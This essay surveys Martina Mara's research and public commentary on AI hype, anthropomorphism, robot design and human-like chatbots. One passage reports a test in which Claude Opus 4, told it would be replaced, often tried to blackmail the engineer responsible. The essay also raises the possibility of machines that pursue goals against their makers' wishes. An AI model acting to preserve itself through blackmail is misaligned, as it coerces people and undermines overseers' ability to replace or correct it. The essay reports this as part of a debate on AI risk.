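# Martina Mara on AI hype and human-like chatbots

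## Mara's case against human-like machines before ChatGPT

Martina Mara (born 1981) is professor of robopsychology at Johannes Kepler University Linz, in Austria. She studies how people experience robots and artificial intelligence (AI), and writes and speaks about this for a general audience. In Austrian and German-language media, she has long argued that the public picture of AI makes it look more human and more magical than it is, and that machines should not pass for people. She held both views before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Her examples before then were androids with silicone skin, care robots and voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa.

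Mara was a journalist before she became a psychologist. Her profile at Johannes Kepler University Linz (JKU) lists a basic course in print media in 2002, and according to a CV from European Forum Alpbach, an Austrian conference organisation, she worked as a print journalist and freelance writer in Vienna from 2004 to 2007. After a master's degree in communication science, she spent several years at the Ars Electronica Futurelab in Linz, the research arm of an institution for art and technology. In 2014 she received a doctorate in psychology from the University of Koblenz-Landau with a dissertation on human-like robots. She became a professor in Linz in April 2018. Austria's infrastructure ministry also chose her for an eight-member council on robotics and AI. Die Macher's *Die Roboter kommen!* described the council while she was still at the Futurelab.

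In 2016 Mara began a technology column for the *Oberösterreichische Nachrichten*, a daily paper in Linz. Her 2018 pieces for the paper include *Fake News, die nächste Generation* ("Fake news, the next generation") and *Können Computer Künstler sein?* ("Can computers be artists?").

The word robopsychology comes from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which features a psychologist for robots. Mara told Fronius, an Austrian technology company, in a 2019 interview that her group in Linz had adopted the name but reversed its meaning, because she was concerned "not about the psyche of the robots, but about human well-being". She answered "Nobody" when the German research foundation VolkswagenStiftung opened an interview from about the same time, *We Need Human-centered Robotics*, by asking who her patients were.

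### Why people see a mind in a machine

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Mind attribution is the part of anthropomorphism that concerns thought, intention, feeling or consciousness. In her work, Mara uses the main theories of why people anthropomorphize, which other psychologists developed.

Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that three things drive anthropomorphism. First, people know far more about being human than about being anything else, so that knowledge comes to mind first, and it comes faster when a thing has a face or a voice. Second, people want to understand and predict what goes on around them, so they may explain a printer's failure to print by saying it doesn't want to. Third, people need social contact, and those who lack it more readily find company in a thing. Designers can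 add or remove a face or a voice, but they cannot control how lonely users are, so plain design can weaken anthropomorphism but probably not eliminate it.

Clifford Nass and his colleagues argued that "computers are social actors", meaning that people apply everyday social rules to computers without thinking about it, even if they don't believe the computer is a person. They held that this happens most readily when the machine speaks, responds to people, or fills a role that normally belongs to a person, such as tutor or salesperson. Schreibelmayr and Mara (2022) review some of the evidence in *Robot Voices in Daily Life*. People treated different voices from one computer as different actors. When an online questionnaire had a voice, they gave socially desirable answers, as they would to a human interviewer.

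Mara's own example is a robot vacuum cleaner. When it rolls towards someone, seemingly intentionally, a simple social relationship already exists, she said in *How Siri and Alexa bring back outdated gender stereotypes*, an interview by Eva Reisinger for the German news site zeit.de from around 2019.

### The uncanny valley and her robot studies

Although people take to human-like things easily, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori doubted that they would always prefer a more human robot. In 1970 he drew a curve of how people respond to artificial figures, based on personal experience and conjecture. On his curve, people like a robot more as it goes from machine-like to somewhat human. Close to full resemblance, the robot seems eerie and their liking drops sharply, recovering only when they can no longer tell the robot from a person. This drop is called the "uncanny valley", and Mori expected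 movement to deepen it.

Mara had seen something like this at the Futurelab. She told VolkswagenStiftung that many visitors "literally recoiled" from the humanoid robots on show. Researchers disagree about the cause, she said, but one possible explanation is that observers cannot decide whether to classify the robot as a human or a machine.

Mara and the psychologist Markus Appel tested whether a story could make a human-like robot seem less eerie. For their *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), 75 people met Telenoid at the Ars Electronica Center, a technology museum in Linz. Telenoid is a puppet-sized robot that transmits the voice, facial expressions and gestures of a human operator. Beforehand, each participant was randomly assigned to read a short story with Telenoid as its main character, a factual leaflet about the robot, or nothing. According to OnFiction's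 *Research Bulletin* (2015), which gives the number of participants as 72, the operator did not know who had read what. Those who had read the story found the robot less eerie than both other groups did.

Readers of the story saw Telenoid as more human-like, and this statistically accounted for their lower eeriness ratings, which is surprising if one expects human resemblance to repel people. Mara and Appel's explanation was that fiction gives meaning to a technology that would otherwise unsettle people. The factual leaflet was less effective, which is in slight tension with Mara's later calls to calm fears through public information, although feeling at ease with a robot is different from understanding it.

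Looks are also only part of what unsettles people. In *Der Pflegeroboter*, the slides for a September 2018 talk on care robots, Mara cited a 2016 study she had carried out with Appel and two other colleagues. Participants found the idea of a robot that feels and has intentions significantly eerier than the idea of a robot as a tool. In Yam et al. (2021), participants, including hotel guests in Japan who dealt with real humanoid robots, found the robots less uncanny when they ascribed fewer feelings to them. These findings are better support than Mori's curve for the argument that robots should present themselves as tools, because they concern the suggestion of a mind rather than appearance.

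The evidence for Mori's curve itself was weaker. *Human-like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, a 2022 meta-analysis by Mara, Appel and Gnambs, pooled 49 studies with 3,556 participants and 131 evaluations of robots. All the studies used the Godspeed questionnaire, on which people rate how human a robot seems and how likeable they find it, usually from one to five. Liking rose with human likeness and then levelled off about three quarters of the way up the scale, but did not fall. However, almost no robot in the data came near the region where Mori had placed the fall. Average ratings of human likeness ran from 1.20 to 4.14, with a median of 2.61, and a third of the evaluations concerned a single model, the NAO. Mara and colleagues therefore concluded that they could neither confirm nor reject the valley. Human likeness explained only about 5 per cent of the differences in liking between samples,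 and the median sample had 21 people. Mori had expected movement to strengthen the pattern, but it did not.

Diel, Weigelt and Macdorman (2022) drew on 72 studies in *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* and noted that the field still had no consensus on theory or methods. In the foundation's interview, Mara had said without qualification that robots become "very scary" when they are too human-like. Her own later figures do not settle whether this is true of androids, but they suggest that ordinary robots, with a head and perhaps two arms, are slightly more likeable when they are slightly more human-like.

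### The likeable tool

Eeriness was only one basis for Mara's advice to designers. Between 2018 and 2022 she also argued from the premise that robots have no consciousness. No prototype worldwide suggested that this would change in the foreseeable future, she told VolkswagenStiftung. Yet the media constantly illustrate robotics and AI with androids (her laboratory has analysed such pictures), and a picture of a complete artificial human implies that a whole person could be replaced. She called this "pure mythology", since AI could not do many things that people do. In her view such pictures do harm because they feed "fears of substitution", as she put it in the abstract of a November 2018 talk, *The demystification of the robot*, and frightened people avoid a technology whose direction they could help to decide.

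She drew design conclusions from this at the end of her care-robot slides. People should always be able to recognise a robot as a machine, which she described as a right to transparency. She suggested a "sympathisches Werkzeug", a likeable tool, as a possible ideal. Developers should stop trying to copy or replace people and instead build machines that complement human abilities. In elderly care, this rules out the affectionate android and favours an exoskeleton that supports a carer's back while she lifts a patient, or a transport robot that fetches the laundry, so that staff have more time to talk to the people they look after. Her example from medicine was reading X-rays, where she said a doctor's experience combined with AI data analysis was unbeatable.

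Mara could point to public opinion. In a Eurobarometer survey of almost 27,000 people in the European Union, 4 per cent named the care of children and the elderly as a priority for robots, compared with 52 per cent for space research, and 60 per cent wanted robots banned from such care. Participants in a 2017 focus group in Linz had similar reservations when they described the ideal care robot. Anita, aged 19, wanted it to move, grip and understand commands, "but not on an emotional level". Ulli, 59, called it an absolute "Blechtrottel" (roughly, a tin idiot). Few of these people can have used such machines, and Mara herself told Fronius that most people had hardly any experience with physical robots. Their opinions are therefore evidence of reluctance rather than of harm.

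Mara's argument leaves a gap between how a machine looks and what it replaces. A robot arm that nobody could mistake for a person can still take a factory job, and an android could in principle assist a nurse. She links the two by saying that human-like robots make people fear being replaced more than mechanical ones do. In a conversation that Ars Electronica published around June 2021, she said it would be naive to assume that no occupations would disappear, but she expected people to remain better than robots at carrying what they had learned into new areas "for a very long time". Her claim that whole people are irreplaceable relies on that forecast, but the right to transparency does not. If anything, the better machines get at human things, the more urgently people need to know that they are dealing with one.

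The VolkswagenStiftung interviewer asked Mara whether fears of AI might be justified, given that the physicist Stephen Hawking had warned it could wipe out humanity. Mara replied that there was an "absurd back and forth" between people like Hawking, who predict dystopia, and people like Mark Zuckerberg, who believe that AI will solve all of mankind's problems. She was wary of both. People produce the data an algorithm learns from and set its goals, so in her view nobody had to fear the system itself, only what people do with it and the false assumptions they feed into it. She would rather discuss the quality of training data and the lack of diversity in technical teams.

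This is a sound description of where bias comes from but a weak answer to Hawking, as her own example shows. Amazon had just abandoned recruiting software that filtered out women because it had learned from past data that women were less often engineers. People had supplied the data and the goal, and the system still did something that its makers had to stop. That is a long way from extinction, but it shows that people don't necessarily control a system just because they made it.

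Mara wanted knowledge to replace both extremes. "Robots are not magic machines," she said in the 2021 conversation; people program them and feed them data. She called for more "AI literacy", a basic public understanding of what the technology can and cannot do. She also wanted robots that work beside people to make their next moves predictable. One of her research projects, CoBot Studio, studied how to do this by putting test subjects in a mixed-reality room with real industrial robots.

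### Alexa, and the trouble with pleasant voices

Mara objected to the gender stereotypes in voice assistants such as Alexa and Apple's Siri. She told Reisinger that their default female voices revived the cliché of the passive woman who takes orders and carries them out. Chatbots with male names, by contrast, appeared in banking and legal advice. People carry habits from dealing with each other over to machines, and she asked why habits from dealing with machines should not also affect how people treat each other. She thought they would not if users clearly perceived the assistants as machines, but the makers had heavily humanised them. She admitted that there was little long-term research on the actual effects, so it remained a conjecture that giving orders to Alexa would lead people to treat women the same way.

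Gender-neutral voices were one remedy under development. Mara was also interested in a more radical one, a voice that sounds like a machine. Her interest was also personal. When her four-year-old daughter began to ask, "Mummy, how is Alexa?", Mara banned the device from the flat.

People like human voices, however, and human-like design can make a machine easier to use. Schreibelmayr and Mara note that speech requires almost no new skills, which makes it intuitive even for beginners. *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (Blut, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes how some firms choose human-like robots so that customers will want to use them, while others choose machine-like ones for fear of the uncanny valley.

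An experiment by Schreibelmayr and Mara did not support the cautious firms. In a laboratory, 165 participants each heard one of five female-sounding voices, which ranged from plainly synthetic to a real human recording. All five were presented as the voice of a service robot. Participants rated the most realistic voice the most pleasant and the least eerie. They were also more likely to give a realistic voice a human name, such as "Julia", while a more artificial one might be called "T380". They were less accepting of talking machines for care and companionship than for navigation or information, but in those social uses they accepted the most human voice significantly more than the other four. The machine-sounding voice Mara had suggested would therefore be somewhat less accepted in care and companionship, where she most wanted people to know what they were talking to.

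She had conceded part of this early on. A robot may have a head and eyes, she told VolkswagenStiftung, provided it remains clearly recognisable as a machine, and a tool meant to be likeable already imitates human company to some degree. She went further in an interview that Ars Electronica published around October 2022 for an exhibition on people and intelligent machines. People often respond with sympathy to robots with rounded shapes and friendly eyes, she said, but studies show that cute machines also make people easier to manipulate, for instance into giving a robot their personal data or even passwords. She therefore called greater acceptance "often too simplistic a goal" for designers. On this view, a pleasant machine can be more worrying than an eerie one, which at least puts people on their guard.

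## ChatGPT and exaggerated pictures of AI, 2022 to 2024

ChatGPT's users type into a text box, and a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce language, writes back. The chatbot has no rounded shapes or friendly eyes. Its release led to much more coverage of AI. Six German quality newspapers and magazines printed 464 illustrated articles about AI in the twelve months from November 2022, compared with 125 in all of 2019.

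In early 2023, Jungnikl-Gossy interviewed Mara together with Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, for the magazine *The Red Bulletin Innovator*. In the article, *Hat künstliche Intelligenz mehr Hirn als unser Hausverstand?* ("Does artificial intelligence have more brains than our common sense?"), ChatGPT appears only in a sidebar, next to apps that make pictures. Mara did not mention it in the conversation, so her remarks concern AI in general.

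### Miracle stories and horror stories

Coeckelbergh complained that people hear little except stories in which technology makes everything better. Mara agreed that the way people talk about AI matters a great deal, but she saw just as many stories about a terrifying future. She said people constantly ask her when the Terminator or the sex robot is coming.

Mara thought that most people who hear the term AI imagine a "magical humanoid" walking through the streets, while the AI they use is in weather forecasts and translation programs, where they don't notice it. Her complaint was that people expect too much of robots and also underestimate how much AI is already around them, because it doesn't look the way they think it should. Coeckelbergh added that people who use AI to influence elections sit in an office, which doesn't make an impressive photograph.

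Mara asked for a "Reality-Check" on both kinds of story. On climate protection, for example, she said that leaving the problem to technology would not work because people have to change too, but that AI could help, for instance by predicting where companies could avoid overproduction. She also said that AI would replace certain occupations, and that this would be welcome if it took over work people don't want to do. She then asked where this world was in which everybody could do as they liked.

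### What the picture study covered

Mara supported her complaint with a study from her laboratory, which she described to Jungnikl-Gossy as an analysis of 10,000 media images. The laboratory had first shown it in 2021 as an installation, *Faces of AI*. Ars Electronica (2021) also gives the figure as 10,000 and describes the pictures as stock images. But *Faces of AI* (LIT Robopsychology Lab, 2021), her team's own account, gives the figure as 20,000 preview images, collected from Getty Images and Alamy under the keyword "Artificial Intelligence".

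The discrepancy matters little, because the evaluation covered a sample of 450 pictures in both accounts. The raters were 118 students in JKU's master's programme in AI. They sorted the pictures by motif, such as robot, brain, network or user, and rated how beautiful each one was, how creepy it was and how human-like it made AI look. They also used their knowledge of the field to judge how realistic it was. A random sample of 450 is enough to estimate a motif's share of the whole collection to within about five percentage points.

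Mara told Jungnikl-Gossy that human-like depictions of AI and threatening ones were the most common, and that people doing something with AI appeared much less often. Neither account gives figures for how often any motif occurred.

Newspapers also print different pictures from the ones agencies sell. In the same six German publications, robots made up 16 per cent of the subjects in pictures with AI articles in 2019, but only 7 per cent in the year after ChatGPT's release. People were by far the most common subject in both periods, at around 45 per cent. Only 8 per cent of the articles about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, came with a picture of a robot. Mara's criticism therefore fits the picture agencies better than the German quality press, though it still partly applies there. Almost all the remaining robots were humanoid, and the people were usually the scientists,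 managers or artists an article was about, so the pictures did not necessarily show anyone working with AI. The figures cover neither tabloids nor Austrian papers.

In her 2022 exhibition interview with Ars Electronica, Mara repeated her point about the fear of being replaced, and said she also feared that exaggerated pictures of AI lead people to greatly overestimate what is technically feasible. She was right to express this as a fear, since the laboratory itself had noted in 2021 that research on audience effects was lacking. Ratings by AI students can identify pictures that look creepy or unrealistic to people in the field, but they don't measure what newspaper readers believe after seeing them.

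Other critics share her suspicion. *Generative AI models generate AI hype* argues that pictures of humanoid robots hide the fact that AI is a tool without agency, and that most of the articles they illustrate are about finding patterns in data. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, the Oxford doctoral researcher Maggie Mustaklem also wants the media to give up outdated images of AI. But agreement among several critics is weak evidence that the pictures affect readers. An experiment that gave people the same article with different pictures and then asked them what AI can do would provide stronger evidence.

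### Autonomy, competence and relationships

Mara has often called for "human-centred" technology, a vague term. When Jungnikl-Gossy asked her what a human-centred future with robots would look like, she named three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence and social relationships. These needs come from self-determination theory, which the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. Mara used them to consider how AI affects the people who live with it.

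Mara thought AI was affecting people's autonomy, their ability to decide for themselves what to do, because algorithms now at least suggest more and more everyday decisions. But she did not think all influence was bad. She did not want an online shop to predict that she would pay 25 euros more for a fancy Scandinavian bowl and then raise the price. But she described herself as very unsporty and said she would immediately take any app that successfully manipulated her into exercising. She might also want algorithms to show her only adverts for climate-neutral products. She asked what was wrong with that if she had decided, as an autonomous person, that she wanted to be influenced.

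Coeckelbergh agreed that choosing for oneself is better, but replied that something may have influenced that choice too. He said people feel obliged to improve themselves and pursue it too obsessively. He had no single right answer, and Mara's examples don't provide one, but they suggest first asking whether the person or the company set the goal. That question distinguishes the exercise app from the shop, but is less useful for an app that someone downloads for one purpose and that gradually steers them towards another.

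Competence is the need to be good at something. Mara's example was again the X-ray, which AI can analyse faster than a doctor can, and she asked how the skills of people and machines could best complement each other. Considering this need reveals a harm that comparing accuracy would miss, since a hospital could get better readings while its doctors came to feel less capable. But the patient mostly needs the right diagnosis. If the machine alone were more accurate than the doctor and the machine together, the doctor's sense of competence would be a poor reason to keep her involved. The three needs don't provide a rule for weighing one person's interests against another's.

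Mara was sharpest about relationships. She said that applications that converse in natural language "act as if they were your friend", while they only take everything you say as "data fodder" and mirror you. Her remark combines two separate issues, mirroring and data collection. A chatbot based on a language model builds each reply from the conversation so far, so it can easily pick up a user's mood and opinions and reflect them back. The company decides separately whether to store the conversation or train later models on it, so a chatbot could flatter a lonely person without collecting her secrets, or the reverse.

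Mara objected to machines that pose as friends, but not to every use of machines to help lonely people. She said it would be great if a grandmother alone at home could get in touch with other people through a social robot. In this conversation she cited no study of how apps that pose as friends affect their users.

### Explaining AI, with music

Mara's remedy was still public explanation. In the subtitle of *The Future is Cognitive*, the abstract of a talk from around May 2024, she calls for people to "demystify" the way they talk about AI. According to the abstract, research shows that users without much technical expertise often have mystified ideas about AI systems and robots, and therefore false expectations. To correct these, she wanted people to be told why a new system is being introduced, how it works and where its limits are before they start working with it. While they use it, the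 system should indicate how reliable its analysis is or, in the case of a robot arm, which object it will reach for next.

The robot arm can easily display its next target, because its control program already contains it. Showing how reliable an answer is is much harder, because a system that gets an answer wrong may also be wrong about how likely it is to be right, and would then show users a reassuring number with a false answer.

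Mara's laboratory was studying misplaced trust before ChatGPT came out. In a game at the 2022 exhibition, visitors hunted for mushrooms with an app that judged which ones were edible, and the researchers varied the version of the AI between visitors. Mara told Ars Electronica that they wanted to learn what trust in such systems depends on and how to counter overconfidence. This research is a useful addition to her call for explanation, because people can know roughly how a system works and still rely on it too much.

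To reach the wider public, the laboratory made a song about AI with the help of citizens, *A Liadl, ans üwa KI*, which is dialect for "a little song, one about AI". JKU lists a press item from June 2023 whose title contains the question of whether AI can be explained intelligibly and the answer "together we'll manage it". In April 2024 the laboratory took the song to the Natural History Museum in Vienna during a European conference on citizen science, and in May to a pop-up shop on the main square in Linz, with live music, workshops and talks. An event at the Ars Electronica Center in September covered what people "should definitely know" about AI.

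A second song, *Hi, AI (134 TWh)*, which the laboratory made with the musicians Yasmo & Flip, is a rap about AI's carbon footprint. According to the LIT Robopsychology Lab, the number comes from scientists' prediction that AI systems worldwide would quickly need up to 134 terawatt hours of electricity a year, an average of about 15 gigawatts. It was the upper estimate in a forecast, so it would be wrong to quote it in 2026 as a measurement of current use. The song's title leaves out the "up to", which is a small example of the exaggeration Mara criticises in others. The subject still suits her argument. If people overlook AI because it is invisible, power stations are a good way to make it visible without drawing a robot.

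In 2025 Mara and four colleagues received a JKU award for communicating science to the general public. The award recognises their work, but it doesn't show whether the songs gave listeners a more accurate idea of AI. Testing listeners before and after a concert would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

### A reality check from 2023, read in 2026

Mara told Jungnikl-Gossy that hardly any physical robot could climb stairs and open doors on its own, although such robots were very prominent in people's minds. She said AI "as it works today" could be helpful as a statistical tool that learns from data and makes predictions. She also wanted an AI assistant to keep her 300 daily emails away from her, and asked with a laugh where these real conveniences were.

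Software has since become much more capable. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 that time was about an hour, on mostly software tasks. METR reported that month, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, that it had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems. The contest asks for full proofs, and its problems were new, so the models could not simply have found the answers in existing text.

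Mara's phrase "statistical tool" still describes reasonably well how AI systems are made, since they learn from data, but it has become a poor guide to what they can do. Many readers in 2023 would have taken a statistical tool that makes predictions to be something modest, like a better weather forecast. The phrase doesn't support that conclusion, because learning from data sets no obvious limit on a system's abilities. Mara did qualify her description with the words "as it works today". But she offered it as a correction to exaggerated stories, and such a correction needs updating about as often as the technology changes.

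The remark about stairs and doors is different because it concerns bodies. Neither a gold-medal score in mathematics nor a program that writes software is evidence against it. Only the performance of robots in ordinary buildings can settle whether it is right. But even in 2023 the remark was a weak reason for calm, given Mara's own account of AI. If the AI that matters is mostly invisible and has no body, people can learn very little about what it might do to them from its inability to open a door.

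### The Terminator question

On 29 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter on AI. More than a thousand executives, engineers and other specialists signed it, most famously Elon Musk. They wanted a six-month pause in developing the next generation of language models. The Austrian sociologist Helga Nowotny writes that the letter further intensified the debate. She describes sceptics on the other side who would rather prevent irreparable damage now than stoke fear of an event without knowing whether or when it will happen.

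Mara's conversation with Coeckelbergh almost certainly took place before the letter, since the magazine still expected agreement on the European Union's AI Act in the first quarter of 2023. It should not be read as her answer to the signatories, but her position was close to that of Nowotny's sceptics. She treated horror stories as the mirror image of miracle stories, and herself raised concerns about prices, privacy, dependence on algorithms and false friends. She called the AI Act a "mega-challenge" because it had to reconcile openness to innovation with fairness, privacy and transparency.

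There is a good case for this, because attention is limited. Someone who is waiting for a killer android may well overlook the online shop that is working out how much she will pay, and in early 2023 such pricing was the more immediate problem.

"When is the Terminator coming?" contains two questions. One is about a metal humanoid with a gun, which Mara was right to dismiss as fiction. The other is whether people can build a machine that pursues its goals against their wishes and then fail to stop it. Such a machine need not be humanoid. Mentioning the Terminator alongside the sex robot makes both questions sound silly, even though the second is serious.

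In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published the statement. Two years later Anthropic published a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at an invented company and was given information that a newer system would replace it. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer responsible, in a scenario that the testers had built to leave it few other options. The executives' worry is unrelated to whether robots look human or menacing. Executives can be wrong about their own products, and neither the statement nor the test establishes that a catastrophe is coming.

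Mara's closest thing to a reply predates ChatGPT. In answer to Stephen Hawking's warning, she said that nobody had to fear the system itself because people supply its goals and data. With Coeckelbergh, she acknowledged "realistic risks" but did not say whether losing control of a system might be one of them. Her earlier answer does not cover the case if a model attempts blackmail in its own maker's tests, because setting its goals and choosing its data was not enough to prevent this.

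## Chatbots that seem human, 2025 and 2026

In her public talks from 2025 on, Mara turned from robots and pictures of robots to chatbots, whose human traits are mostly in their wording. JKU lists a talk on 21 October 2025, *Spricht hier jemand?* ("Is somebody speaking here?"), about the "risks and side effects" of simulated humanity in chatbots. Her talk on 13 February 2026, *Maschinen, die wirken wie wir* ("Machines that seem like us"), was about the humanisation of AI and trust in information.

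The October title borrows a phrase from the warning in German medicine advertisements, which suggests a product with legitimate uses and some hazards people should know about. The February title is more specific about the harm, which is presumably that people believe a false answer more readily when a machine gives it in a human manner. Neither title names a culprit or a remedy. "Humanisation" can be the work of a maker, a journalist or a user, but "simulated humanity" sounds like something a company builds into its product. That would fit Mara's complaint, from about 2019, that makers had heavily humanised their voice assistants.

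Mara continued her work on pictures. On 26 February 2026, she, Meloni and Meyer published *Faces of AI*, a four-page article in the magazine *Interactions* that shares its title with her laboratory's 2021 installation of stock images.

"Is somebody speaking here?" is a good title partly because it combines three questions that need different evidence. Surveys and experiments can settle whether people attribute minds to chatbots. It is harder to find out whether this harms them, because researchers have to follow what happens to them afterwards. Questionnaires for users can't answer whether a chatbot has a mind, because that is a question about the machine.

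### "I understand how you feel"

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister has stopped speaking to her, and it replies, "I understand how you feel." The word "I" implies a speaker. "Understand" describes something minds do, and "how you feel" implies knowledge of another person's inner life, which people usually get by having had similar feelings themselves. The reply also seems human because it comes just when a friend would say it, and a warm voice would add to that impression.

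The sentence isn't plainly false, since a language model can often detect that the writer of a message is hurt and fit its reply to that. But the woman may also infer that the chatbot has been through this too, that it cares how things turn out with her sister, that it will keep her secret, or that its opinion of the sister is worth having even though it is based on only one side of the story. Each of these inferences could be wrong independently of the others.

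A plainer reply might be, "Your message describes a painful break with your sister. This chatbot can help you draft a letter to her, or you could talk to someone who knows you both." This still responds to her distress and offers help, but it no longer claims to feel sympathy. Replacing only the pronoun would do much less, because "The system understands how you feel" still claims understanding. Critics were objecting to "I" in computer dialogue by 1993, and later proposals include having the program state that it is not human, or making its language terse and emotionally neutral.

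People differ in how strongly they respond to such cues. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (2026), Cohn, Cooper and colleagues presented 1,530 American adults with a simulated language model that called itself either "I" or "The system", in text alone or in text and speech. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, anthropomorphized it consistently less. *Anthropomorphism in AI* (2026) likewise found that adults anthropomorphize chatbots more than teenagers do, and women more than men. People who expressed more positive emotion, particularly joy, also anthropomorphized more. Safeguards that cover only minors would therefore miss many of the people who most readily anthropomorphize chatbots.

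### What AI knowledge predicts

Mara's main study of the question, *Beyond Disposition*, appeared in April 2026 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Mara, Bauer, Tschopp, Grosswieser and Kraus asked whether people's personality or their knowledge of AI better predicts how human a language model seems to them. Participants read realistic excerpts from a conversation with a model, according to *Paper accepted at the CHI Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems* (2026), a notice from Human-IST, the Swiss research institute where Tschopp works.

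The model was Google's LaMDA, which became famous in 2022 when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine published a conversation with it as evidence that it was sentient. He had asked leading questions, and its answers had agreed with him. The conversation is a good test case because its text suggests a mind about as strongly as text can.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a software vendor's summary of the paper, gives the sample as 307 members of the general public and 130 AI experts. The researchers measured participants' AI knowledge, enjoyment of thinking, need for structure, and loneliness. They then fitted a path model to estimate, all at once, the links from these four factors to anthropomorphism and from anthropomorphism to two consequences, the intention to use the AI and moral care. Moral care means concern for the AI itself, which might, for example, make someone reluctant to switch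 it off.

In both groups, people with more AI knowledge anthropomorphized LaMDA less, while none of the three traits predicted anthropomorphism. People who saw it as more human also showed more moral care. The averages that OwnYourAI reports give some idea of the size of the differences:

| Average score | General public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI knowledge | 1.74 | 2.90 |
| Anthropomorphism | 3.14 | 2.72 |
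| Moral care | 2.47 | 2.01 |
| Intention to use | 3.26 | 4.10 |
| Enjoyment of thinking | 3.56 | 4.06 |

The experts scored only 0.42 points lower on anthropomorphism, so expertise did not make LaMDA seem like a mere machine. Knowledge may not explain all of that difference, since the experts also differed in other ways, such as enjoying thinking more.

Among laypeople, those who found LaMDA more human were keener to use it. But experts, who found it less human, were much keener to use it than laypeople, which suggests that seeming human is not the main reason people want to use a chatbot. Human-IST also reports that experts who anthropomorphized the model more tended to feel discomfort. A company that wants experienced customers may therefore have little to gain from making its chatbot seem human.

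The result for loneliness conflicts with the theory that people who lack company find it in things. Mara had looked at the same link in robots a year earlier, as a co-author of *Lonely Minds and Robotic Bonds* (Leichtmann, Gollob and colleagues, 2025). Reading someone else's conversation offers a lonely person no company, which may explain the missing link. The same people might respond differently after a month of their own chats. LaMDA is also old, and someone who knows how unreliable the models of 2022 were might judge a newer one less severely.

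### Whether lessons would help

Human-IST describes knowledge as "a central lever" for getting people to reflect on their use of AI. The study cannot establish this, because the researchers measured knowledge without changing it. People who already doubt that machines have minds may be more drawn to learning how they work, or a scientific education might produce both the knowledge and the doubt. People who have studied AI may also know which answer their field regards as naive and avoid giving it on a questionnaire, although they thank the chatbot like everyone else.

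A test would randomly assign people to a lesson about language models or an equally long lesson about something else. They would then talk to a chatbot about a personal problem, and the researchers would measure what they believe about the chatbot, what they tell it and whether they follow bad advice. Repeating the measurements months later would show whether the lesson's effects lasted.

Chen and colleagues (2025) came close to this by randomly assigning people to watch a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Those who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models than the other groups did. A few minutes of video can therefore change what people believe, which supports Mara's long-standing view that how people talk about AI matters. But the companion video only encouraged people to see a mind in the models,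 which is easier than persuading them that there isn't one.

Mara has three newer projects that could supply the missing evidence. UPLIFT_AI, which according to JKU runs from February 2026 to July 2028, studies how employees in Upper Austria perceive AI and aims to improve their AI skills. If some employees received training a few months before others, the researchers could compare the two groups before the second was trained. ExplAIn Together, which the Austrian Science Fund supports until February 2028, involves citizens in developing explanations of AI, and those explanations could serve as the lesson in an experiment. *Future-ready*, which runs until August 2027, aims to "decode" AI in immersive worlds. Its researchers could compare a virtual environment with a cheap leaflet. None of these projects will answer the question without a comparison group, because people's views of AI will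 change between 2026 and 2028 regardless of what they are taught.

### Wording, warmth and trust

In her February talk, Mara linked humanising AI to trust in information. The evidence for this link is mixed, partly because researchers have made AI seem human in very different ways.

A few human-sounding words in a description seem to have little effect on whether people trust an AI system. In a 2024 experiment, 954 people read about two fictitious AI systems and said which they would trust. Some descriptions used language that made the system sound like a thinker, an agent, a living thing or a communicator, and others avoided it. Overall, people did not trust the systems more when the descriptions were human-like. Trust depended more on the kind of product in combination with the kind of human-like language. The researchers measured only what people said about products they had never used,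 so the result doesn't rule out an effect in conversation.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reached a similar result with about 800 people, who answered questions before and after seeing material about AI. On the measure that changed most, the average fell by 0.29 points after human-like wording about language models and by 0.41 after plain wording. In a second pair of groups, it fell more after human-like wording (0.75) than after plain wording (0.69). If the wording had a strong effect, the difference should have been in the same direction in both pairs. Years of reading human-like wording might still have an effect that one session doesn't.

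Telling people outright that an AI is sentient is a much stronger intervention. The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, describes four experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Sentience did more than autonomy to make people see thoughts and emotions in the AI and give it moral consideration, but autonomy did more to make it seem threatening. This suggests that Mara's criticism of the media applies more strongly to headlines about conscious chatbots than to sentences in which a program "thinks".

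Conversation is closer to what Mara warns about now. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (2026), Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues had 115 people, averaging about 21 years old, talk to a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0. Each participant had 18 short exchanges on one topic, such as biology or relationship advice. For 58 of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot to vary its warmth and competence among minimal, medium and maximal levels. For the other 57, it varied its cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales.

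Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised ratings of human-likeness by 1.3 points but trust by only 0.6. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points and had no significant effect on human-likeness. This counts against the idea that people believe chatbots because they seem human, since trust in this experiment depended mostly on how competent the chatbot seemed. A cold, fluent chatbot that confidently gives false answers could mislead people quite well, so removing friendly phrases from chatbots would solve only a small part of the problem.

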